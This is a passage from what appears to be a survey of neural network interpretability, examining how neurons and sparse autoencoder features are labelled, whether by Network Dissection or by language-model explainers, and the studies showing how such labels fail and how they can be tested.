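The swimming hole example does not prove that unit 483 behaves as its formula suggests. The other three networks don't contain unit 483, yet two of them also predicted "grotto" and the third predicted "hot spring". Mu and Andreas take this agreement as a sign of a bias in the training pictures, which all four networks share. Blue water probably changes many units at once, so the new prediction could come from any of them. The igloo example is better evidence about a particular network, since only the ResNet-18 predicted "clean room", but it also changes more than one unit.

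One could test whether unit 483 caused the change by making the water blue while holding the unit at its original value. If the network then answered "swimming hole" again, the unit would be responsible, and if it still answered "grotto", something else would be. The four examples were also selected, so they show that formulas can guide such edits but not how often the edits work.

### Accuracy when a named unit fires

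Mu and Andreas's scene network tends to be more accurate on the pictures that make a unit fire when the unit's formula has a higher IoU (the correlation of 0.31 mentioned earlier). In their language network, accuracy on the inputs that make a unit fire tends to fall as the IoU rises (r = −0.60).

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" attributes the difference to the concepts available for labelling units. The image annotations are objects, parts and scenes that people consider relevant to recognising a place, so a unit that matches them is probably tracking something useful. The language concepts are mostly single words and parts of speech, which can't capture whether one sentence follows from another. A unit that fits a simple rule about words is therefore likely to be a shortcut, like the one for "nobody". The negative correlation was also stronger when only short formulas were allowed,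 which fits this explanation. So a close match between a unit and its label doesn't show that the unit helps the network answer correctly, and in the language network it suggests the opposite.

Neither correlation shows what the units do. Suppose a unit fires on snow, and the network uses other units to recognise snowy scenes well. The network's accuracy will be high when the unit fires, even if the network never uses that unit's output. If a unit fires on most inputs, the network's accuracy on those inputs will be nearly the same as its overall accuracy, whatever the unit's role. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof that a network encodes a concept, or the lack of an explanation as proof that it doesn't.

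### Names for both ends of a feature

More recent work on language models mostly labels sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. Each feature has an encoder, which determines from the model's activations when the feature fires, and a decoder, which is the direction the feature adds back to the activations when it fires. A label based on the texts that excite a feature describes the encoder. It may be a poor guide to the decoder, because the two can differ.

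Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) proposed describing features by their outputs as well. One of their methods multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into a score for each possible next word. The highest-scoring words are the ones the feature promotes most directly.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply the same idea to a feature's encoder and decoder, using only the model's weights. They compare the encoder with the vectors for input words to find which words activate the feature, and compare the decoder with the vectors for output words. They then judge whether each resulting word list is coherent by how similar the words are in spelling and meaning, and by how concentrated the list is on a few words.

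In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent input words are common in the early layers but almost absent after the first third of the model. Coherent output words are nearly absent in the early layers but appear for over half of the features in the last layer. Across the layers of two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features have coherent output words. Changing Liu and Deng's thresholds changes that share but has little effect on the pattern across layers.

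They checked the output lists by setting features to zero. Removing a feature with a coherent list changed the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a matched feature without such a list. Other features steer the model's attention by influencing which earlier words the next layer draws on. Removing one of these disturbed the attention it was supposed to steer far more than removing a matched feature did. This role may have no natural description as a topic, so a label such as "legal terms" could correctly describe the texts that activate the feature and still miss what it does.

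Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use a language-model agent to describe what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output, and test each description separately. To test the input description, the agent writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related ones that shouldn't, and at least 80% of each kind must behave as predicted. To test the output description, it amplifies the feature and checks whether the description fits the words that become more likely. If a description fails, the agent revises it, for up to ten rounds.

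Of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, 215 passed both tests. Liu and colleagues then compared the two descriptions of each of those 215. The descriptions were equivalent for only 29.3% and different but related in meaning for 63.7%. For the remaining 7%, the researchers could not establish a connection.

| What the feature responds to | Words that become more likely when it is amplified | Relation |
|---|---|---|
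| Construction materials | Mortar, limestone, blocks | Equivalent |
| Tourism | Malibu, Kauai, Puglia | Related |
| Trucks | Load, freight, sleeper | Related |
| The word "alone" | Horrible, disgusting, cruel | Related |
| The word "progress" | Whilst, enquiry | None established |

The feature for "alone" has a label that fits its inputs but misleads about its effect. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, calls it "isolation and individualism", based on the texts that activate it. Amplifying it to make the model write about solitude would instead make words of disgust and cruelty more likely. "Strong disapproval" would describe this effect better, but it would be a poor description of the texts that activate the feature.

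The 70.7% share of pairs with different meanings is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the differences are expected in a model that predicts what comes next. The word "tourism", for example, is often followed by a destination. A reader who knew only the input label could have guessed "freight" from "trucks", but hardly "cruel" from "alone". Liu and colleagues sorted the pairs using a language model and then reviewed them, and another reviewer might draw the line between "equivalent" and "related" elsewhere. Amplifying a feature can also push the model's activations outside their normal range, so the promoted words show what the feature can do, but not necessarily what it contributes to ordinary text.

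### When a correlate is not a cause

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by ranking them on how closely their activations follow it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether such a ranking also predicts what happens when someone removes or amplifies a feature. In general, it doesn't. Suppose two features always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet removing it doesn't change the output. Ordinary inputs can't reveal this, however many are tested, because the two features have the same value on all of them.

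The argument applies to any score calculated only from activations and the accompanying outputs, and even more strongly to IoU, which ignores the outputs.

In a model whose weights are available, the missing information is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention as

α = average of (change in the activations × gradient of the output)

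where the product is summed over all the activations and the average runs over prompts. They compare this with a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the relation between a feature and the output and predicts the effect from its slope. The probe can go wrong because the true relation is curved, or because it credits the feature with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. It can also miss effects at words it doesn't examine. When the intervention removes a feature, a further error arises if the feature tends to be strongest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it, or least.

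In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They selected 39 features for this task using FDFI, a recent method for ranking features by importance. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, although it changed the activations four times as much as removing the feature ranked 23rd. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Most people would expect a feature found by searching for those connected with the right answer to raise it. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

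The wider results come from four language models and up to eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple addition. When Guo and colleagues removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output score would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases where the removal had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it predicts zero for any feature that is inactive at the last word of the prompt, and they counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe also overestimated the size of effects among features chosen by the ranking method, where the actual effect per unit of amplification was typically only 3% to 5% of its estimate.

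Gradients describe the effects of small changes, so estimates based on them can fail for large ones. Guo and colleagues found that the estimates were still useful when they amplified features by about as much as the features' highest observed activation, but were badly wrong for most features at five times that amount. The only safe way to learn the effect of such a large change is to make it and measure the result. Even an accurate measurement doesn't show that the feature is necessary for the behaviour, because another feature may be able to supply the same information, as other units did for the sentiment neuron.

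## Automatically written labels in language models

A language model has too many features for people to label them all by hand. The sparse autoencoders that Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* extract over a million features from Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, with 32,768 in each of its 32 layers. Another language model labelled these features, a practice known as automated interpretability.

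### From top texts to a score

The procedure has four steps, whether the unit is a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature:

1. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model and records the unit's activation at every token (a word or a piece of a word).
2. A language model, the explainer, reads the passages that activate the unit most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common.
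3. A second model, or the same one in a new role, sees only the description and predicts how the unit behaves on other passages.
4. The match between prediction and behaviour becomes the label's score.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this scoring method. In its version, called simulation, the second model predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Simulation requires a lot of computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that require less. In detection, the second model only has to pick out the passages on which the unit fires. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and has to decide whether the marked tokens are the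 ones that activate the unit.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used detection to test labels for 100 neurons. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new passages. The neuron was active in ten of them, chosen with a preference for strong activations, and silent in the other ten. Labels for the neurons of an ordinary small model scored 56.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, so they were almost useless for prediction.

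A high score on such a test is less informative than it looks. If the judge makes no mistakes, the expected score is

½ × (share of active passages that fit the label) + ½ × (share of silent passages that don't)

The first share is the label's precision, but recall barely affects the score. Suppose that 1% of passages mention coffee, and that a unit fires on half of these and on nothing else. All the passages that activate the unit fit the label "coffee", and only 0.5% of the other passages do, so the label scores 99.7% with a recall of 50%. If the unit instead fires on every coffee passage and equally often on something unrelated, recall is 100% and precision is 50%, but the score is only 75%.

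A label therefore loses points on this test for leaving out part of what the unit responds to, but loses very few for covering far too much. An explainer can raise its score with a vaguer phrase, which fits more of the passages that activate the unit and still excludes nearly all of those that don't.

### The GPT-2 neurons

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. These labels are now mainly of historical interest, but they are the most thoroughly checked of their kind. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15, a correlation that accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Scores were lower in deeper layers, and the descriptions tended to be too broad.

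OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues count about 1,700. Either count is well under 1% of the neurons. OpenAI acknowledged that most explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. It also warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the explanation only describes a correlation.

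Huang and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring labels were accurate. They drew 300 at random from those scoring at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence, to test whether the neuron would fire. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the label. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid.

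These labels were among the best of 307,200. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their label (recall), and 50% of the words on which they fired fit it (precision), so someone who inferred the concept from a neuron's firing would be wrong about half the time. The labels do contain information, since randomly paired neurons and labels scored zero on a measure that combines recall and precision.

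The test was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, because GPT-4 had written the labels from only the strongest activations. Some of the missing precision may therefore come from weak activity that the labels were not meant to cover.

A label can score above 0.8 and still do this badly because the original score used only ten passages, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron labelled "year 2000 and 2001" that fires on "2000" but not on "2001". The score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance is about 0.5%. Their own test uses examples of everything the label covers, so about half of them would contain "2001".

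Some of the errors show what a better label would have been:

- A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and stays silent on days that don't follow "on". It seems to respond to certain things that come after "on", of which days are the most common.
- A neuron labelled as responding to small or minor changes fires about as strongly on "drastic", "major" and "enormous". "The size of a change" would fit better.

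At least six of the 100 faulty labels that the researchers inspected involved antonyms. In most of the others, the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to the label, as a polysemantic neuron would.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. They again swapped neuron values between prompts, this time for a chosen share of the neurons at once, on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres or putting a verb into the past tense. On most tasks, with numbers the exception, neurons chosen by their labels did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations closely followed the relevant words did much better than either group, so the labels had missed more useful neurons. Even then, changing the model's behaviour took hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task on which a single neuron was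 enough.

### Coffee and coffins

OpenAI's o4-mini labelled feature 30028 in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues found that the feature responds to the token "coff", and so also fires on "coffin". They then suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continues with "coffin", but this time it wrote "casket" and similar terms instead.

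The feature is consistent, since its effect on the output matches what activates it. Only the label is wrong, and "words containing 'coff'" would be a good replacement. Ronge and colleagues conclude more broadly that a feature for a string of letters undermines the claim that autoencoders extract human concepts. That is a fair objection to the claim, but people can still understand and describe a spelling pattern.

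They give several other examples from the same model:

| Label | Layer | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | 18 | Fires on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | 18 | Also fires on "exposure" in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 18 | Fires after "cup of" or "drank", even if the next word is "poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
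| Mentions of climate change and its impacts | 15 | Is active on 96.67% of all tokens |

The last feature is the most extreme. Only a small fraction of ordinary text is about climate change, so the feature must fire almost entirely on other things. The label presumably describes the feature's strongest activations, as with the BERT neurons whose top sentences changed from one text collection to another.

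Nobody knows how common such errors are. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also found features whose labels fit well, including a different coffee feature in layer 18 that responds to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and an abstract feature for regret and sadness.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, differing only in their random starting point, and checked which features recurred. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the automatic labels of features that almost never recur, and in 11.3% of the labels of those that nearly always do. Features that respond to fragments of words are therefore common, and explainers often label them as such.

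The coffee label probably went wrong because coffee comes up much more often than coffins. Suppose 95% of the feature's activations are on coffee. Ten active passages then have a 60% chance of containing no coffins, and if one does contain a coffin, the label loses only one point out of 20. The explainer could have written "words containing 'coff'", but there was little reason to prefer that to "coffee".

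### A feature with a gap

Some features don't fire on cases that their label plainly covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate a word's first letter, which is convenient to study because the right answer is known for every token. In layer 3 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short".

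The model still has the information that "short" starts with S. A different feature, 1085, fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", and the direction it adds to the activations includes a component for "starts with S". That component is only about a fifth as large as in feature 6510, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other feature did. When the researchers took out the "starts with S" component first, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

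Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to how sparse autoencoders learn. Training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding the model's activations accurately with as little feature activity as possible. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction needs both, with a total activity of 2. If it has a feature pointing along the sum, it needs only that feature, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours the second, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

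They confirmed this in a small artificial example with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed one feature, present in 5% of cases, so that it occurred only alongside another, present in 25%. The autoencoder's version of the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases where it should have fired.

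Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of language-model autoencoders, mostly for Gemma 2 2B but also for small Qwen and Llama models, and found absorption in every one. The share of cases a feature misses varies. For feature 6510, the harmonic mean of precision and recall is 0.81. Precision can't exceed 100%, so recall must be at least 68%, which means the feature misses at most about a third of the tokens that start with S. Making an autoencoder less sparse doesn't solve the problem, because its first-letter features tend to gain recall but lose precision.

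An explainer is unlikely to detect this kind of gap, because it works from passages on which the feature fires. The detection score is also unlikely to reveal it, because the score depends so little on recall. Chanin and colleagues found the gap only because they had a complete list of the words that should have activated the feature.

Feature splitting, a related effect, does less harm. In layer 0 of the same model, one feature responds to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". Both would be easy to label correctly, although "starts with L" would be too broad for either.

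### One label for many features

Even an accurate label may not identify a feature, because it may be equally true of many others. McCann calls this *descriptive collision* (*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, 2026). He reanalysed 722 labelled features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. The features have only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", is used for 101 features in 18 layers.

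McCann also measures how much a label narrows down which feature it refers to. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer). If *n* features share a label, someone who has read it still needs log₂ *n* bits to identify the feature. The average over all the features is 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

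These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical feature. The fifteen most common labels cover 45% of the collection, and all fifteen concern singular and plural forms or gender. A random sample of features would cover more subjects and share fewer labels. People wrote these labels, but McCann argues that features should share automatic labels at least as often, because explainers receive less information about each feature's behaviour and the score doesn't favour specific labels.

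The wording of an automatic label may be unique without helping a reader tell the feature from its neighbours. Llama 3.1 8B has over 150 features whose labels mention coffee, but Ronge and colleagues found only three with exactly the same wording, "references to coffee". These three are in different layers and behave differently. The five coffee features in layer 18 all have different labels. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label and compared how strongly the five features responded. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets.

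The annotators' notes suggest that the features labelled "plural nouns" differ from one another. Some are for algebra or scientific text, and others predict words such as "are" and "were". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have a note containing a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". Someone who sees only the short label, repeated a hundred times, misses these details and might conclude that the features are duplicates.

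### Labels for models that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high average score shows that a model has learned the concepts in its labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each autoencoder and to do the fuzzing test.

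In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smaller models, which agrees with earlier work where scores separated trained from random single-layer models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the model couldn't recognise a word from one sentence to the next. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test was working.

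The control also suggests that labels can come from patterns tied to individual words, since even a random network gives each word a consistent pattern of activations that an autoencoder can find. Features from the random models mostly fire on one token or a few, and a label naming that token can be perfectly accurate. Features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but not in the random models. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only whether the label predicts when the feature fires.

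Many of the labels for random models may be true, so this isn't a failure rate in the usual sense. But it would be a mistake to infer from them that training had given the model a concept. Network Dissection's longer formulas are better in this respect, because for untrained image networks they became unspecific lists of colours, which a reader could recognise as a warning.

### Compared with a dissection label

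Free text removes one cause of bad names, the fixed list that left a unit for vertical rails with the label "cradle". But the coffee feature got the wrong name even though the right one was available. The two kinds of label differ in other ways too:

| | Network Dissection | Label written by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible names | About 1,200 listed concepts | Any phrase |
| Basis for the name | The top 0.5% of activations over the whole dataset | A small number of passages, mostly those with the strongest activations |
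| Score | Overlap on the same pictures | Prediction on other passages |
| Effect of cases the unit misses | Lowers the score | Hardly affects the detection score |

Scoring on new passages is an improvement because a label can't score well just by fitting accidental features of the examples that produced it. However, IoU counts every annotated pixel on which the unit fails to fire, so a gap like the one at "short" would lower the score if the dataset contained enough such cases.

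Both methods are meant to summarise a unit in one short name. For dissection labels, this led to a similar amount of sharing. About 430 of the 512 units (84%) in Mu and Andreas's network had the same one-word label as another unit.

Free text also makes it harder to tell whether a label is right. In Network Dissection, "bus" refers to a definite set of annotated pixels. Huang and colleagues point to GPT-4's label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Over 30% of the GPT-2 labels contain the phrase "related to", so two people could test the same label and reach different verdicts because they disagree about whether, for example, an oven is related to pizza.

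### Labels as hypotheses

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because single neurons are so often polysemantic, so the poor results for GPT-2's neurons may not apply to the features these autoencoders find. There is good evidence that features are easier to label. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports higher scores for them than for the alternatives it tested, even when it scored the labels only on randomly chosen text. The advantage therefore didn't come entirely from the strongest activations, although scores were considerably lower on random text than when top examples were included.

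Sparsity seems to help even without an autoencoder. *Sparse Transformer* trained a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at a time. The model's neurons scored 86.6% on the 20-passage test, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary model of the same width. Because of how the test treats recall, the higher score mainly shows that the labels cover more of what the neurons respond to.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that recur from one autoencoder to the next also get higher detection scores than the rest and contribute much more to the model's predictions. GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether a feature recurs from the text of its label alone, which would not have been possible if the labels bore no relation to their features. Some badly labelled features may therefore matter little to the model, but that can't be assumed of any particular one.

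Researchers who produce these labels have often been modest about them. OpenAI called its GPT-2 explanations "imperfect", and Ronge and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Anthropic treats automatic labels as hypotheses about what features represent. Anthropic's researchers had also warned that some features might still be polysemantic at low activations.

The labels are worth publishing as hypotheses, since a hypothesis can be useful even if it is often wrong. Labels that are right half the time still save a researcher from starting with a million unnamed features. But they only help if someone tests them. A person who searches for "coffee" gets over 150 candidates for Llama 3.1 8B and has to choose between them by name. The label "references to coffee" gives them no reason to test the feature on an unrelated sentence, such as one about a funeral.

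## How to test a label before relying on it

Ronge and colleagues exposed the label "references to coffee" with a sentence about a funeral. It was a good test because it contained the letters that activate the feature and nothing that the label describes. A sentence about espresso would have tested for a different fault, and another hundred sentences containing the word "coffee" would hardly have tested anything. A name makes claims about recall, precision and role, so it needs at least one test for each. Two more tests show whether the results hold for other texts and for weaker activations:

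| What a reader assumes from "coffee" | What to try | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires whenever coffee comes up | Texts about coffee, including some that mention only "espresso" or "latte" | It stays silent |
| It fires on nothing else | A random sample of everything that activates it, and near misses such as "coffin" and "tea" | It fires without any coffee |
| It behaves the same way elsewhere | Both checks again on another collection, such as novels or computer code | The results change |
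| Its weak responses are about coffee too | Texts from every part of its activation range | The weaker ones are about something else |
| The model uses it to deal with coffee | Setting it to zero, or amplifying it | Coffee words are no more affected than others |

The second check takes little work. Reading 100 firings, drawn at random from all of them and not just the strongest, gives the precision to within about ten percentage points. The first check takes more work because the coffee texts have to be collected without using the feature. If a researcher collects them by looking at what the feature fires on, recall is 100% by construction. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a partial solution, which is to generate new texts similar to a feature's known examples and check whether the feature fires on them. This would probably reveal that a "starts with S"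 feature misses "short", but it is less likely to reveal that a feature misses a kind of text unlike any of its examples.

### Scores that overlook one kind of fault

Most studies give each label a single score, and many of the scores in use barely penalize names that are too narrow, or names that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 published evaluation methods into one framework, called NeuronEval. Each method computes its score from two lists, one with the unit's activation on each input and one with the concept's presence in each input.

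Oikarinen and colleagues' two sanity checks test a scoring method by corrupting a correct label and checking whether its score falls. The Missing Labels Test deletes about half of the concept's recorded occurrences, and the Extra Labels Test doubles their number by adding false ones. A method passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every version of the tests.

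The middle columns of the table below are for an invented unit that fires on exactly the 100 inputs, out of 100,000, that show its concept, so every score starts at 1. The last two columns give Oikarinen and colleagues' results for real units in image and language models.

| Score | Invented unit, places deleted | Invented unit, places added | Real units whose score fell, places deleted | Real units whose score fell, places added |
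|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 0.58 | 0.999 | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |

IoU, correlation over all inputs, the F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. Balanced accuracy, as Bau and colleagues used it for the airplane unit, failed the test for narrow names. Correlation over top and random inputs, which OpenAI used to score its GPT-2 labels, failed the test for broad names.

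Most of the failures happen because the concept is rare. When a concept is present in more than 10% of inputs, every score except precision passes the Extra Labels Test on idealised units. When it is present in one input in a thousand, doubling the number of inputs labelled with it affects so few inputs that accuracy barely changes. Sparse autoencoder features are trained to fire rarely, so the choice of score matters most for them.

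The same pattern appeared with units whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues used several metrics to score every pairing of unit and label, then measured how well each metric separated the right pairings from the wrong ones, with 1 as perfect separation. Correlation over all inputs reached 0.88 and IoU reached 0.81, but correlation over top and random inputs reached only 0.66.

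The sanity checks use random deletions and additions, whereas real mistakes are not random. However, Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the random additions with real broader categories. They also acknowledge a more serious limit, which is that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable. IoU passes both tests, but IoU also produced the label "bullring".

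Tests on generated inputs have their own bias because the inputs are incompletely labelled. If a program draws ten pictures of dogs, the researcher knows that those ten show a dog, but pictures made for other prompts may contain unmarked dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such incomplete labels restrict researchers to scores that fail the Missing Labels Test and therefore favour narrow names. Scores that pass need the concept marked in a fair sample of all inputs, and that sample must be large if the concept is rare. A thousand random texts would contain about one example of a concept found in one text in a thousand. For rare concepts, it is more practical to estimate precision and recall separately, from a sample of the unit's firings and a sample of the concept's occurrences.

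### Looking for counterexamples

The detection test hardly penalises a label that is too broad. A feature that responds only to coffee might be labelled "drinks". If 1% of the silent texts mention a drink, the label still scores 99.5%, but if half of them are about tea or wine, it scores 75%.

To evaluate explanations, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for sentences that closely resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. They report that these sentences refute labels more effectively and expose biases in existing labelling methods. They also revise each explanation step by step and write it as a set of components instead of one phrase, because they find that ordinary explanations tend to be too broad and to leave out a feature's other meanings. A label's score on these hard cases isn't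 its error rate on ordinary text, where the label "drinks" would still be right about most sentences because most mention no drinks.

Labels for abstract behaviours need testing most, because a feature labelled "reasoning" may respond only to words that often accompany reasoning. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that researchers had picked out by comparing texts with and without reasoning. They inserted tokens associated with the features into other text to see whether the tokens were enough to activate them, and used a language model to search for counterexamples. The published version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports counterexamples that include reworked reasoning texts in which a feature is suppressed. In a small follow-up experiment, amplifying features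 hardly changed benchmark performance. The paper's conclusion is limited to the settings it studied, but it is a reason for caution about any label that describes what a model is doing rather than what a text is about.

### Testing the role against a control

An intervention also needs a control, because changing any active feature may alter the output a little. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) is a good example of a design with controls. It trained autoencoders on four layers of two small Pythia models and named each feature after the next token that was most over-represented where the feature fired. It accepted a name if the token was more than four times as common there as usual. This rule rejected all 16 meaningless features used as controls, such as random directions and features that almost never fire.

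They then took the 150 most strongly associated features from each layer and removed them one at a time, using text that had played no part in the naming. For each feature they computed

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error of the difference

where ΔL_C is the increase in the model's prediction error at places with the named token, and ΔL_other the increase elsewhere. A name had support if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Of the 405 features that they could pair with a control of similar activity, 45% passed, ranging from 24% to 58% between layers. Only 0.5% of the controls passed.

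The names are therefore informative about the features' roles, but the evidence supported the role a name suggested for only 45% of the features. Some of the other 55% may still play that role, because another feature can make up for a missing one, or the effect can be too small to detect.

Controls matter for ordinary label scores too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for random baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Without the baselines, a researcher would probably take the 0.90 as strong evidence that training had found meaningful features.

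When many features are tested at once, a few will pass by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) deals with this by giving each feature a random stand-in, called a knockoff, and keeping the feature only if it predicts the answer clearly better than the stand-in. It kept 129 of 512 candidates, with the threshold set to allow one false discovery for every ten features kept. But a feature that predicts the answer doesn't necessarily cause it, as Guo and colleagues showed for feature rankings in general.

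Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, uses ablation instead, with a test that a researcher can stop at any moment. The test keeps a running number for each feature, called an e-value, which starts at 1. After each ablation, the researcher multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1 if the model doesn't need the feature. The e-value of an unneeded feature then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often somebody looks. With *K* candidates, the *k* features with the highest e-values count as discoveries if each e-value is at least

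*K* / (*k* × *α*)

where *α* is the share of false discoveries to allow on average.

Khera tried this on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The test found six features out of 89 candidates at *α* = 0.05, so each must have had an e-value of at least 297. Knockoffs found none on the same data. Five of the six features had published interpretations that fit the task.

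The test measures whether the model needs a feature, not what the feature should be called. For example, the model apparently needs the sixth feature, although its published name doesn't clearly say why. The result also doesn't show that the other 83 features are useless. On an artificial task with known answers, the test made no false discoveries in ten runs, but it was better at finding features with large effects than those with small ones.

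### Whether the label or the feature is at fault

When a label fails its tests, a better label may fix the problem, or the feature may have no pattern to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool for telling these cases apart and tried it on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the tool shows texts from four levels of activation, labels written by three language models and three scores for each label. The user first checks whether similar features divide a concept arbitrarily, then whether the labels fit the texts. If they don't, the user identifies what went wrong. A classifier trained on these judgements then classifies the remaining features.

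Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on the task and reached these results:

| Diagnosis | What it means | Share of features, by researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels fit | 45% to 51% |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no coherent pattern | 43% to 46% |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in spelling or form | 0.4% to 7% |
| Missed context | The labels omit a topic, field or tone | 1.5% to 4.5% |
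| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.1% to 0.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the autoencoder, so better prompts for the labelling model would not help. That may be right, but the shares behind that conclusion are unreliable. Each researcher judged only 85 to 106 features fully by hand, and 18% to 24% of those were noisy. These features weren't a random sample, because the tool had picked them for being typical or difficult. The classifier supplied nearly all the other judgements. On 233 features that one author labelled separately with help from a language model, the researchers' own judgements had an average F1-score of 0.60 to 0.65 over the five diagnoses, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's.

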